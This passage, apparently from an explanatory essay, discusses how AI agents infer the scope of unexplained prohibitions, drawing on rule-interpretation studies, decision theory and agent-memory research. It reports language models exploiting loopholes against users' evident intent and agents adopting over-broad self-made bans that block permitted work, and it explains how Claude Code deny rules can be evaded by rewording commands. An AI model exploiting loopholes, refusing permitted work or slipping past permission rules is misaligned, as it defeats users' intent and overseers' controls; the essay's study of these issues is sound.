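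| Brought into the restaurant | Said the rule was broken | Is it a dog? | Does it bother customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet dog | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| A guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| A stuffed, dead dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| A robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| A cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| A goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The wording mattered more than the purpose, since far more people objected to the quiet dog than to the robot. The guide dog got almost the same ratings as the quiet dog, but only about half as many people thought it broke the rule. Presumably they felt that a blind customer has a claim of her own. An agent that knew both the wording and the stated purpose could still miss this kind of exception.

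In the second study, 200 volunteers judged whether actions violated four rules, including the ones about vehicles and shoes. The estimated chance of seeing a violation was 62 percent when an action broke only the rule's wording and 22 percent when it defeated only the rule's purpose. The pattern was the same among people with legal training.

Those participants had also answered separate questions about the wording and the purpose, which turned out to affect their judgments. In a third study, 175 people judged borderline cases, and each answered only one kind of question. Judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with the wording (0.55). To find out whether the borderline cases or the single question had produced this result, Struchiner and colleagues ran a fourth study with 364 people and clear-cut cases. The table gives the average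 agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person broke the rule.

| Also asked whether the person was to blame? | Broke only the wording | Defeated only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Yes | 4.58 | 3.45 |

Without the question about blame, people gave the wording no priority. Struchiner and colleagues think that people who could express their moral view by answering the blame question took the other question to be about the text. The blame question may therefore explain much of the preference for wording in the first two studies.

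The experiments therefore support textual bans less strongly than the 62 and 22 percent figures alone would. An overseer who marks a step without comment uses the same mark for every kind of objection, which is closest to the condition in which wording and purpose counted equally. The volunteers also knew the rule and its purpose, while the agent has to guess both.

### Understanding the purpose and dodging it

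Someone who knows what a rule is for may still look for a way around it. A survey of 260 parents about 425 children, reported in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, found that children exploit loopholes often and in many ways. A workshop version, *Loopholes*, reports that this behavior starts at around age five or six. The proposed cause is a conflict of goals combined with pressure to cooperate, so that the child wants neither to comply nor to refuse openly. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that both adults and children expect a loophole to have milder consequences than open disobedience.

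An agent faces a conflict when a ban gets in the way of its task. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested language models in a similar conflict. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many gold rings as it could, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Giving the user a single ring technically satisfies the request. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did this in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 objects to give away or when the objects were nearly worthless.

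It had understood the request. When Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one, every model except three of the smaller ones answered "more than one" every time. In another experiment, the models applied an ambiguous tax rule of the form "A and B or C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B were among the models more inclined to choose whichever reading gave the lower tax, and to switch readings when the researchers swapped the rates.

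The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers explicitly gave them the competing goal, so the results don't show how often today's agents look for loopholes unprompted. But they do show that a model can understand a purpose without acting on it. An agent could explain why the overseer objected to the budget email and still post the figures in the shared channel, on the grounds that she had marked only an email as wrong.

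### Teaching a model the rule or the reason

Developers face the same choice when they train a model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Fortune (2026) reported a company statement that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behavior so that they can apply broad principles in new situations.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the benefits and drawbacks of clear rules. They are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they don't cover every situation, and they can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgment and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It reserves firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where a model's own judgment may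 not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it.

Anthropic also gives a reason based on its current understanding of generalization, which is that training a model on even quite narrow behavior often changes the model's broader understanding of itself. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than "meeting the needs of the person".

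This danger differs from that of an over-broad ban because the model draws the wrong conclusion about what sort of agent it is, which could affect actions that no ban mentions. Anthropic is describing training, not what an agent infers from one correction during a job, and it presents the example as a risk rather than an experimental result. The example still supports attaching reasons to any corrections that a developer later uses as training data.

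### What permission settings can enforce

An agent's own interpretation of a ban is only one safeguard, because the software around the model can also block actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users of its programming agent, Claude Code, can write rules that block a whole tool, commands that match a pattern, or calls in which one input has a certain value. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model outputs.

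| Ban | Can a deny rule express it? |
|---|---|
| Exact-act | Yes, by giving the full text of a command, though the same act written differently gets through |
| Tool | Yes, and the tool disappears from the model's view |
| Argument | Partly, by matching names, paths and values, but not what a file means |
| Purpose | No |

Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". A rule that matches unencrypted web requests to one site misses encrypted requests to that site and requests that reach it through a redirect. A rule against the command that uploads code fails if the model puts an option in the middle of the command. A rule on a file's path likewise wouldn't cover the budget figures after someone pasted them into a new file.

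Each rule can also test only one input, so it can't block a specific combination of two. Suppose an email tool had separate inputs for the recipient and the file, and a user wanted to stop the budget from going to a client. One deny rule could block everything sent to the client and another could block the budget from going to anyone, but together they would also block sending the agenda to the client and the budget to the finance department. The user can't fix this by adding an exception, because deny rules override even more specific allow rules.

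Claude Code can check something closer to purposes in its "auto mode", where a classifier reviews actions before they run, using rules written in ordinary prose. Anthropic advises companies to describe where they keep sensitive data and which audiences may see it, so a company could write that clients must not see cost data until they have agreed on a price. The classifier also comes with a rule against sending data to outsiders. A user can override the milder prohibitions with an explicit request, but not with a general one. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. By the same logic, asking it to "get the client ready for the meeting" wouldn't authorize it to send the budget.

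But the classifier has to make judgments, so it has the same weaknesses as purpose bans. It also reads only the user's messages and the commands that Claude runs, not their output, so it may not detect that a file with a harmless name contains the margins. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends deny rules, which apply before the classifier runs. A company could deny the email tool access to its finance folder, if the tool's inputs allow it, and use the classifier to catch the same figures elsewhere.

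When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the prompt states which commands the approval will cover. A refusal has no such scope, but the user can add a comment, which Claude receives as the reason for the denial and then continues working. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, Claude Code stops, so Claude doesn't continue by guessing what was wrong.

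## When is it better to be too broad, too narrow, or to ask?

Stopping after an unexplained refusal, as Claude Code does, prevents a second violation, but an agent that stopped at every doubt would get little done. Whether it should go ahead with an action depends on how likely the action is to be forbidden, and on how harmful it would be to take a forbidden action or hold back from an allowed one.

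Let p be the probability that the action is forbidden, L the cost of a violation, and B the cost of needless abstention, which means leaving undone something that was acceptable. If the agent goes ahead, its expected loss is pL. If it abstains, its expected loss is (1 − p)B, because abstaining costs something only when the action was acceptable. Abstaining is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

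p > B / (B + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the overseer considers a violation nine times as bad as a needless abstention, L is 9 and B is 1. The threshold is then 0.1, so the agent should abstain from anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being forbidden.

The table applies this to the probabilities that followed from ten unmarked emails and an overseer who catches 10 percent of violations. The last column gives the value of L at which the decision would change.

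| Action | Chance it is forbidden | Expected loss if the agent goes ahead | Expected loss if it abstains | Goes ahead if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing the client an agenda | 3.7% | 0.34 | 0.96 | 25.8 |
| Summarizing the budget on the internal wiki | 32.1% | 2.89 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Posting other internal figures in a channel shared with the client | 53.5% | 4.81 | 0.47 | 0.9 |

The agent sends the agenda and takes neither of the other two actions. If it had instead adopted only the most likely ban, the purpose ban, it would have published the wiki summary, accepting an expected loss of 2.89 to avoid one of 0.68. At most one of the argument ban and the purpose ban is right, but the agent in effect obeys both, so it doesn't have to decide between them.

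Whether the agent should go ahead or abstain can change with the stakes, even if its beliefs stay the same. If the agent could delete a mistaken wiki summary before many colleagues had read it, L for publishing might be only 2, and the agent should publish. The agenda email is wrong only if the tool ban is the correct reading, and the reason for a tool ban might be that an intruder is reading the company's mail. If that would make sending the email 50 times as harmful as leaving it unsent, the threshold falls to 2 percent and the agent should not send it. The agent should therefore base L on the harm the action would do under the particular ban that would make it wrong, because a general figure for "a violation" can be misleading.

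### What a question is worth

The agent can also ask before it acts. Let q now stand for the loss from asking a question, including the overseer's time and the delay. If her answer is always right, the agent loses only q. Asking is then worthwhile when q is below the smaller of the two expected losses, which is 0.34 for the agenda, 0.68 for the wiki summary and 0.47 for the post. If q is 0.4, the agent should ask about the summary and the post but send the agenda without asking.

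A question about one action is worth most when p is at the threshold, where both expected losses equal BL / (B + L), or 0.9 in this example. This maximum is always less than B, so an agent should never ask about a single action when the burden of asking exceeds the value of the action. It could just leave the action undone. This holds however large L is. If L for the wiki summary rose from 9 to 9,000, the question would still be worth 0.68, because the agent would abstain anyway and the answer could only save it from abstaining needlessly.

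One answer can settle whether to take several actions, though. If the agent is about to send agendas to 20 clients at once, a question worth 0.34 for one email is worth 6.7 for all of them. An answer about one kind of action can also help the agent decide about others, because it changes the probabilities of the bans. If all three actions in the table are pending, asking about the wiki summary is worth 1.00, and so is asking about the post. Asking "What was wrong with the budget email?" would settle all three and is worth 1.48.

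It is tempting to ask whichever question would reveal the most about the ban. The usual measure is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. When the agent thinks the answer to a yes-or-no question will be yes with probability p, the question is expected to yield

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 0.23 bits for the agenda, 0.91 for the wiki summary and 1.00 for the post. Asking about the post reveals the most, but asking about the summary is more useful for a single decision. The post is more likely to be forbidden, so the answer will more often confirm the agent's earlier choice to abstain.

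The overseer's answers may also be wrong, perhaps because she has a different file in mind. *CAPTURE* (2026) models a question as having a fixed penalty and an answer with a known error rate. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of asking about the wiki summary falls from 0.68 to 0.32, and the value of asking about the agenda falls from 0.34 to 0.21. Asking about the post is worth nothing, because the agent would abstain whatever the overseer said. Even if she said the post was fine, the chance that it is forbidden would fall from 53.5 percent to 11.3 percent, which is still above the threshold. An agent that simply obeyed the answer would do worse than one that never asked. *CAPTURE* also notes that combining the answer with prior evidence can beat acting on the answer alone.

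### How language-model agents decide when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same calculation into a procedure for language-model agents. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then generates questions, simulates the possible answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

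Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, had to be tuned separately for every task and cost, and it doesn't account for the stakes. In the budget case, it would make the shared-channel post the most urgent thing to ask about, as the comparison in bits does. But they told the agents what success was worth, whereas an agent with a marked fault has to estimate L. The procedure also relies on the model's self-reported probabilities.

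Other work trains agents to ask better questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes scoring a question by how much the question and its answer raise the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. This should discourage the vague, safe questions that models tend to ask. However, the most informative question may not be the most useful one, as the wiki summary shows.

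The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information and cannot be undone. To measure the decline, the researchers removed details from 84 tasks and supplied them at different points in the run, so the agents never had to notice that anything was missing. Four models made more than 6,000 runs in total.

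On one set of tasks, agents that learned a missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at a rate of 0.78, almost as high as with full instructions (0.80). Agents that learned it halfway through succeeded at a rate of 0.44, close to the 0.40 of agents that never learned it. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

A ban is closer to what Gulati and colleagues call a constraint, and learning about a constraint stayed useful for longer. On code repair tasks, the success rate was 0.81 when agents learned the constraint early, 0.68 when they learned it 90% of the way through, and 0.56 when they never learned it. This contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. But some of these averages come from only about a dozen combinations of task and model. The finding also may not apply to disclosures, because an agent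 can't undo telling a client a figure the way it can rewrite code that broke a constraint.

In a further 300 sessions, three models could ask a simulated user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a session and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50 percent of the way through, which is too late to ask about a missing goal. Newer models have replaced these three, so the rates are weak evidence about today's agents, but they show how much the habit varied between models given the same tasks.

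### Why over-broad bans last

The threshold treats each action as a separate decision, so it leaves out a long-run drawback of over-broad bans. When a ban is too narrow, the agent makes new mistakes, which the overseer may mark. But an agent that never sends the agenda gives her nothing to approve or mark, and its log looks just like that of an agent that is right to abstain. The game-playing agent that wrote itself a rule against untried combinations of ingredients was in this position.

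An agent that reads a ban too narrowly corrects its mistake only as fast as the overseer catches violations. If the overseer catches 10 percent of them, the agent would commit ten violations on average before the first mark, for a total loss of 90. Each unmarked post would also make the agent slightly more confident that posting is acceptable.

Organization theorists have studied the mistake of generalizing too broadly as the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. They stop trying these options and so never discover the mistake, whereas they keep choosing options that at first seem better than they are and soon find out. The bias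 is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. It comes from how learners gather evidence, though it can look like a timid temperament.

The bias can arise even when a learner only samples an option less often after poor results. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner starts with two samples of an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If those two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. On average, a first average of +1 then shrinks to about 0.17, because ten new payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 only recovers to about −0.67. Across many such learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59 percent of them end up below zero. An agent that uses email less often after a fault, without giving it up, would therefore still tend to judge email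 too harshly.

Correct Bayesian reasoning only partly solves this. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners are right on average even when they sample less after bad results. But if payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners still end up too pessimistic, and a minority who are too optimistic balance them out. If a company ran many agents, each learning from its own log, most of them could become too cautious about the same harmless tool.

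### Dangerous bees

Bans are harder to learn from than a single disappointing option, because the agent also has to work out which features made an action wrong. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied how people make mistakes in this situation. Participants saw cartoon bees that varied in four features (legs, wings, antennae and body pattern) and chose whether to harvest each bee's honey or stay away. Harvesting from a friendly bee earned them one point, and harvesting from a dangerous one lost them three. Four of the 16 kinds of bee were dangerous, all sharing a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae.

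Some participants found out what a bee was like only if they approached it. About 20 percent of them learned the true rule, and about 45 percent settled on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding all spotted bees. Most participants who also found out about the bees they avoided learned the true rule.

Participants with a one-feature rule never got stung again and were typically convinced they had mastered the task. But they avoided a third of the friendly bees. Someone who avoids all spotted bees never finds out that the ones without antennae are harmless. Rich and Gureckis call such a stable false belief a learning trap.

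The abstention threshold doesn't protect against this trap. The threshold is 25 percent when a sting loses three points and a missed harvest loses one. Half of all spotted bees are dangerous, so a person who notices only spots is right to avoid them. The person's mistake is describing the bees by one feature when the danger depends on two. Suppose the overseer's real rule also combines two features, such as that internal figures must not go to clients. If the agent stopped sending clients anything, or stopped using the figures even with colleagues, none of its steps would be marked wrong under this rule again, and it could conclude that it had learned the rule.

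Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, found the same trap in an earlier experiment with 101 people. Those who had to approach a bee to learn about it approached more bees than the others at first, so they didn't lack curiosity. By the end, they approached fewer friendly bees than they had at the start. In a final test without feedback, they chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for people who had seen every outcome.

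Simulations with a standard model of how people learn categories helped to locate the cause. The model fell into the trap when it learned to concentrate on some features and got feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it got the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. The trap therefore arose because the model's choices determined which feedback it got, not because it got too little.

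The result seems reliable. The replication record in FORRT's *The limits of learning* lists two successful replications, one with an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports a partial replication with 215 adults, in which 39 percent of those who had to approach a bee to learn about it ended up with a one-feature rule.

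Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs for some participants, so that most bees lost them a point and only those with the special combination earned three. These participants were much more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues think losses made them pay closer attention. But the reversal also meant that a person with a one-feature rule would approach all spotted bees, including the ones without antennae, and get stung. The oversimplified rule had become too permissive, so following it exposed the mistake. The improved learning fits the difference between over-narrow and over-broad bans at least as well as it fits the attention explanation.

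### Watching someone who knows the rule

A trapped learner could also notice that other people approach the bees it avoids. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) used a similar bee task and let participants see a partner's choices but not the results. This helped in two of three experiments.

In the first experiment, the partners were other participants. Only seven trapped people had a partner who knew the full rule, and one of the seven escaped, too few to distinguish from chance. The second experiment used a computer program as the partner. About a third of the 25 trapped people who watched it follow the full rule learned that rule, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. In the third experiment, participants also read their partner's rule in words, and 80 percent of the trapped people with a well-informed partner escaped.

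A partner with a different one-feature rule was much less help, although that partner also approached some of the bees that the trapped person was avoiding. Under 10 percent of trapped people escaped after watching such a partner, and just over 30 percent escaped when they also read the partner's rule. More than 15 percent of those who read the rule adopted it and fell into a different trap. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, similarly concluded after five experiments that most trapped people stayed trapped after watching someone follow the best rule, largely because they couldn't work out what the rule was.

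An agent can often see what its overseer does. If she regularly emails agendas to clients, that is evidence that she didn't mean to ban the email tool when she marked the step as wrong. But the agent would probably learn more if she told it in one sentence what she had objected to.

But more evidence may not be enough. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*, points out that people can hold on to false beliefs even when all the information is freely available. In one experiment he cites, participants ignored a disease's rarity for up to 200 rounds, even though they saw after each round whether they had been right. Similarly, in the 2015 version of the bee experiment, only 40 percent of the people who saw every outcome could name both relevant features afterwards. An agent that has recorded its ban in terms of the wrong slot might likewise keep the ban after seeing evidence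 against it.

### When one violation is too many

Since over-broad bans don't correct themselves, the agent has a reason to try a doubtful action now and then. Suppose the same action will come up N times, and the overseer would certainly see the first attempt and judge it correctly. One trial has an expected cost of pL, after which the agent knows what to do. Abstaining every time has an expected cost of N(1 − p)B. The trial is better when

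p < NB / (NB + L)

For a single occasion, this equals the original threshold, and it rises as N grows. The wiki summary has a 32.1 percent chance of being forbidden, so if L is 9, a trial is worthwhile if the agent expects to write at least five such summaries.

An irreversible harm outweighs this argument when L exceeds the agent's total possible gain from using the action later, if it is acceptable, multiplied by the odds that it is. A client that learns the company's margins can use them in this negotiation and in later ones. Suppose that makes the shared-channel post 500 times as bad as abstaining needlessly. A trial would then be worthwhile only if the agent expected at least 575 later occasions to use the action. If the first violation does all the damage, for example by losing the client, the mark that follows an over-narrow ban teaches the agent the rule too late to use it.

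The agent should therefore stay too broad where a violation is severe and permanent, and gather evidence without committing one. Asking gives the same information as a trial without risking L. Gulati and colleagues cite a proof by Plaut and colleagues (2025) that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, so an agent that faces such harms may never be able to stop asking.

### Expiry dates, supervised trials and reviews

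The simplest remedy for an over-broad ban is to let it expire. Denrell and March found that learners are more willing to try risky and new things when they adapt more slowly or remember past results less reliably. But the same forgetfulness makes them more likely to persist with bad options. An expiry date has a similar drawback, too, because it ends correct bans along with mistaken ones.

Letting caution expire also works badly when the overseer misses most violations. Suppose the agent's caution about the wiki summary lapses and it publishes one. If the overseer catches 80 percent of violations, one summary that she doesn't mark as wrong is enough to bring the chance that summaries are forbidden below the threshold. If she catches only 10 percent, the agent would need 14 unmarked summaries, and all 14 would be violations if summaries really are forbidden. Expiry dates suit minor harms and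 bans whose reason has a natural end, such as when a price is agreed.

In a supervised trial, the agent prepares the action and the overseer inspects it before it takes effect. For example, the agent could save the wiki summary as a draft that only she can open. A wrong guess then takes some of her time but discloses nothing, and she may find it easier to judge a finished summary than to answer a general question about summaries. The trial also gives the agent evidence it would never have produced by itself.

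In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that children aged four to seven were less likely than adults to avoid doubtful choices and so fail to learn which were safe. Both groups expected these choices to turn out badly, but the children tried them anyway. Adults who were given the kind of evidence that children produce learned as the children did, so their reasoning was good enough once they had that evidence. An overseer might help an over-cautious agent in the same way, by supplying the missing cases without making the agent any bolder.

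Reviewing old bans is the best remedy when the possible harm is severe, because the agent never has to perform the action. The overseer needs a log of the actions the agent decided against, and the ban behind each decision, to see how much useful work she is losing. She could start with the bans that block the most work. If the agent has skipped 12 wiki summaries in three months and expects to face 12 more, settling whether the ban should cover them is worth up to 8.1, about 12 times as much as asking about a single summary.

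She should also look at some randomly chosen abstentions, since random feedback kept the simulated learners in the bee task out of the trap. When she lifts a ban, she should write down what she originally objected to. If she only approves one wiki summary, the agent may add an exception for that summary and keep withholding the rest.

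## What happens when language-model agents turn failures into rules?

An overseer can review an agent's bans only if the agent writes them down. Many agents do, because a language model doesn't remember one task when it starts the next. With Reflexion (2023), an agent writes a short reflection after each attempt and rereads it before later ones. With ExpeL (2024), it also extracts general insights from past attempts and retrieves similar attempts as examples. Newer methods build on these two, and in all of them the agent has to decide how broad to make its rules.

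### A ban on untested gems

Learn2Play Bench, the set of text games mentioned earlier, has hidden rules that Li and colleagues invented so that no model could already know them. In one game, GemForge, players combine raw materials into gems and fuse those into more valuable ones. Five recipes make first-tier gems, four turn these into second-tier gems, and two make third-tier gems. Any other pair turns to slag, and the player loses both ingredients.

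The agent that banned untried combinations ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and used EvoTest, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions as it gains experience. It had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. Its instructions for the fifth episode then prohibited all second-tier and third-tier fusions. This rule created a learning trap by excluding many pairs the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

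One failure was weak evidence for such a broad ban. Suppose ten pairs are possible at some tier, and the agent thinks it equally likely that four of them work and that none do. If four work, a randomly chosen pair will fail 60 percent of the time. One failure should therefore raise the agent's belief that none work from 50 percent to only 62.5 percent.

The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 in its five episodes, out of a maximum of 791. The best human player reached 99.9 percent of the maximum. The agent's score had leveled off by the third episode, before the ban appeared in its instructions, so the ban can't explain why progress stopped and could at most have kept the agent from improving again.

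Li and colleagues say the case shows how rewritten instructions can generalize beyond an observed failure. They warn that it does not show that condensing experience into rules causes the average differences between methods. Their other GemForge results support this caution. Opus 5 did worse with EvoTest, reaching an average peak of 10.7 percent of the maximum over three runs, than when it carried nothing from one episode to the next (24.4 percent). Another model, Kimi K3, did better with EvoTest (81.8 percent) than with full records of its earlier episodes (28.6 percent). The standard deviations between runs were mostly large (31 points for Kimi K3 with EvoTest), so three runs are weak evidence of which method suits this game.

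Agents also overgeneralize when no method condenses their experience. In another GemForge run, Opus 5 worked in OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, which kept its earlier interactions available. After a failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. The ban may well have been correct, because GemForge has no recipes beyond the third tier. But Opus 5 lost points by assuming that any other fusion missing from its list wouldn't work.

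### Full records or condensed lessons?

Li and colleagues compared six ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next across all 20 games. The table gives each method's average peak score and its average score over all episodes, as percentages of a reference score for each game.

| What the agent carries over | Kimi K3, peak / average | Opus 5, peak / average | GPT-5 Mini, peak / average |
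|---|---|---|---|
| Full records of earlier episodes (Memory) | 63.3 / 48.0 | 60.9 / 48.2 | 48.7 / 37.3 |
| Rewritten instructions and a program that tracks the game (EvoTest) | 62.4 / 48.0 | 66.1 / 51.3 | 47.5 / 31.8 |
| Short lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 61.6 / 40.4 | 64.8 / 48.8 | 53.5 / 34.4 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 / 40.1 | 60.2 / 45.3 | 51.9 / 32.5 |
| Procedures drawn from successes only (Agent Workflow Memory) | 56.1 / 37.0 | 50.7 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 28.9 |
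| Nothing | 54.7 / 31.9 | 53.4 / 36.6 | 48.7 / 30.5 |

Full records did best with Kimi K3, but EvoTest and Reflexion had higher peaks with Opus 5. Averaged over the three models, full records had the highest average score and improved the most from early to late episodes, while Reflexion had the highest peak. Some of these gaps are small. Full records and EvoTest are 0.9 points apart, but Kimi K3's peak with a given method had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points between runs in each half of the games.

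Li and colleagues suggest that full records do well because the agent can go back to the original evidence when an earlier conclusion turns out to be wrong. This is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways. EvoTest adds a program, Agent Workflow Memory ignores failures, and full records contain far more text than a list of lessons. The comparison tests formats of memory, and a format can do badly because its rules are too broad or too narrow, or because it leaves out useful details.

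Condensed lessons should help most when the details change but the underlying rule doesn't. In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between episodes. Li and colleagues measured how many points Opus 5 gained per episode in these games and in control versions that repeated the same details.

| Method | Points gained per episode, same details | Points gained per episode, changing details |
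|---|---|---|
| Full records | 3.76 | 2.88 |
| Reflexion | 3.33 | 2.70 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.48 | 2.09 |
| EvoTest | 1.92 | 1.07 |

Full records lost more from the change than Reflexion and ReasoningBank did, as one would expect, but they still came out slightly ahead.

An agent can also generalize from the wrong feature of its past attempts. In a game called Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. One GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. It wrote in its notes that its policy was to always choose the same position. A Kimi K3 agent generalized about taste instead. It compared the accepted dishes and worked out that sourness made no difference.

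Li and colleagues propose linking each stored rule to the interactions behind it, so that an agent can check the rule when new feedback arrives. After the budget email, an agent might store "don't show clients internal figures" with a link to the email, the draft and the overseer's mark. If the overseer later lets a client see a cost summary, the agent could follow the link and see that it based the rule on one unexplained mark.

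### Rules that have to earn their length

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns failures into rules more systematically. The agent first attempts training tasks. For each failure, a language model compares the agent's steps with the correct steps, looks for the original reasoning error, and proposes an if-then rule. This is explanation-based generalization in which a language model supplies the explanation.

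In one example, the agent had to find the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. It asked its tool for the grandfather directly and got an error. Under the resulting rule, which covers family relationships in general, the agent should work through intermediate relatives, for example by finding the mother and then her father.

The agent in this system learns much more from each failure than an agent does from a marked fault, because the model that writes the rules also sees the correct steps. Its instructions forbid words specific to the query or the tool, so it can't write the narrowest kind of rule, a ban on the exact act. The system keeps a rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the query that produced it.

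The system then translates each rule into symbols under five headings: subject, circumstances, recommended action, strength of the rule and category of tool. These work much like the slots in the budget example. The system can then measure a rule's length without differences in wording affecting the result.

To choose among the rules, Gao and colleagues use the minimum description length principle. This treats a set of rules as a way of compressing the data, and prefers the set for which the rules and the data they leave unexplained take the fewest bits to write down. For n failures, of which the rules correct k, the cost is

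cost = α × (number of symbols in the rules) + data cost

data cost = −k log₂(k/n) − (n − k) log₂(1 − k/n)

The factor α sets how much each symbol adds to the total. The system starts with all the rules and can either delete a rule or widen a rule about one tool to cover that tool's whole category. It makes a change only if the total falls, and stops when no single change would lower it.

For example, suppose the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, which gives a data cost of 72.2 bits. One rule has six symbols at half a bit each, so deleting it would save 3 bits. If only one of the 80 corrections depends on that rule, deleting it raises the data cost by 2.0 bits, so the system deletes it. If two corrections depend on it, deleting it would raise the data cost by 3.8 bits, so the system keeps it.

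Gao and colleagues tested the method on two collections of tasks. ToolHop questions require several tool calls in a row, and BFCL mainly tests whether a model picks the right tool from many. The table gives the percentage of test queries that Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, answered correctly.

| Stage | ToolHop rules | ToolHop, random queries | ToolHop, unseen tools | BFCL rules | BFCL, random queries | BFCL, unseen tools |
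|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 0 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Rules written from failures | 72 | 27.6 | 42.1 | 151 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| After deleting and widening | 67 | 31.1 | 43.1 | 121 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

Accuracy rose at both stages, while the later stage reduced the number of rules. Gao and colleagues also asked a language model to merge the rules without checking how the merged rules affected the agent's behavior. On random BFCL queries, the merged rules gave 52.1 percent accuracy, compared with 54.8 percent for the unmerged rules. An agent that merges the rules in its own list of bans could similarly reduce its accuracy.

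### Short rules and small sets

Dropping a condition from a ban makes it shorter but usually makes it cover more actions, so description length tends to favor broader bans, while the size principle favors narrower ones.

The exact-act ban on the budget email restricts all four slots, while the purpose ban restricts only one. If each restriction takes one symbol and each symbol adds one bit, the exact-act ban's three extra symbols make it 2³ = 8 times less probable than the purpose ban before the agent considers the evidence. Under strong sampling, the size principle raises the exact-act ban's relative probability by the same factor of 8, so the two effects cancel in this example.

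A Bayesian learner can use both a rule's length, which affects the prior, and the number of actions it covers, which affects the likelihood. RIMRULE uses only length. It measures fit to the data by how many failures the rules correct, not by how many actions they cover. A one-symbol tool ban and a one-symbol purpose ban would therefore tie if they corrected the same failures, even though the tool ban covers five times as many actions. Leaving out the size principle makes sense because failures in the agent's own attempts are a case of weak sampling.

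Length also has a weakness, because it depends on the available symbols. "Letting a client see internal figures before a meeting" is short if the vocabulary has a symbol for it and long if the system has to combine several. In RIMRULE, a language model creates several versions of the vocabulary from the rules themselves, and the system chooses the most compact one. How the model divides up the subject matter therefore affects which rules survive, much as how the ladders were divided into rungs affected the number of candidate bans.

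### What the objective leaves out

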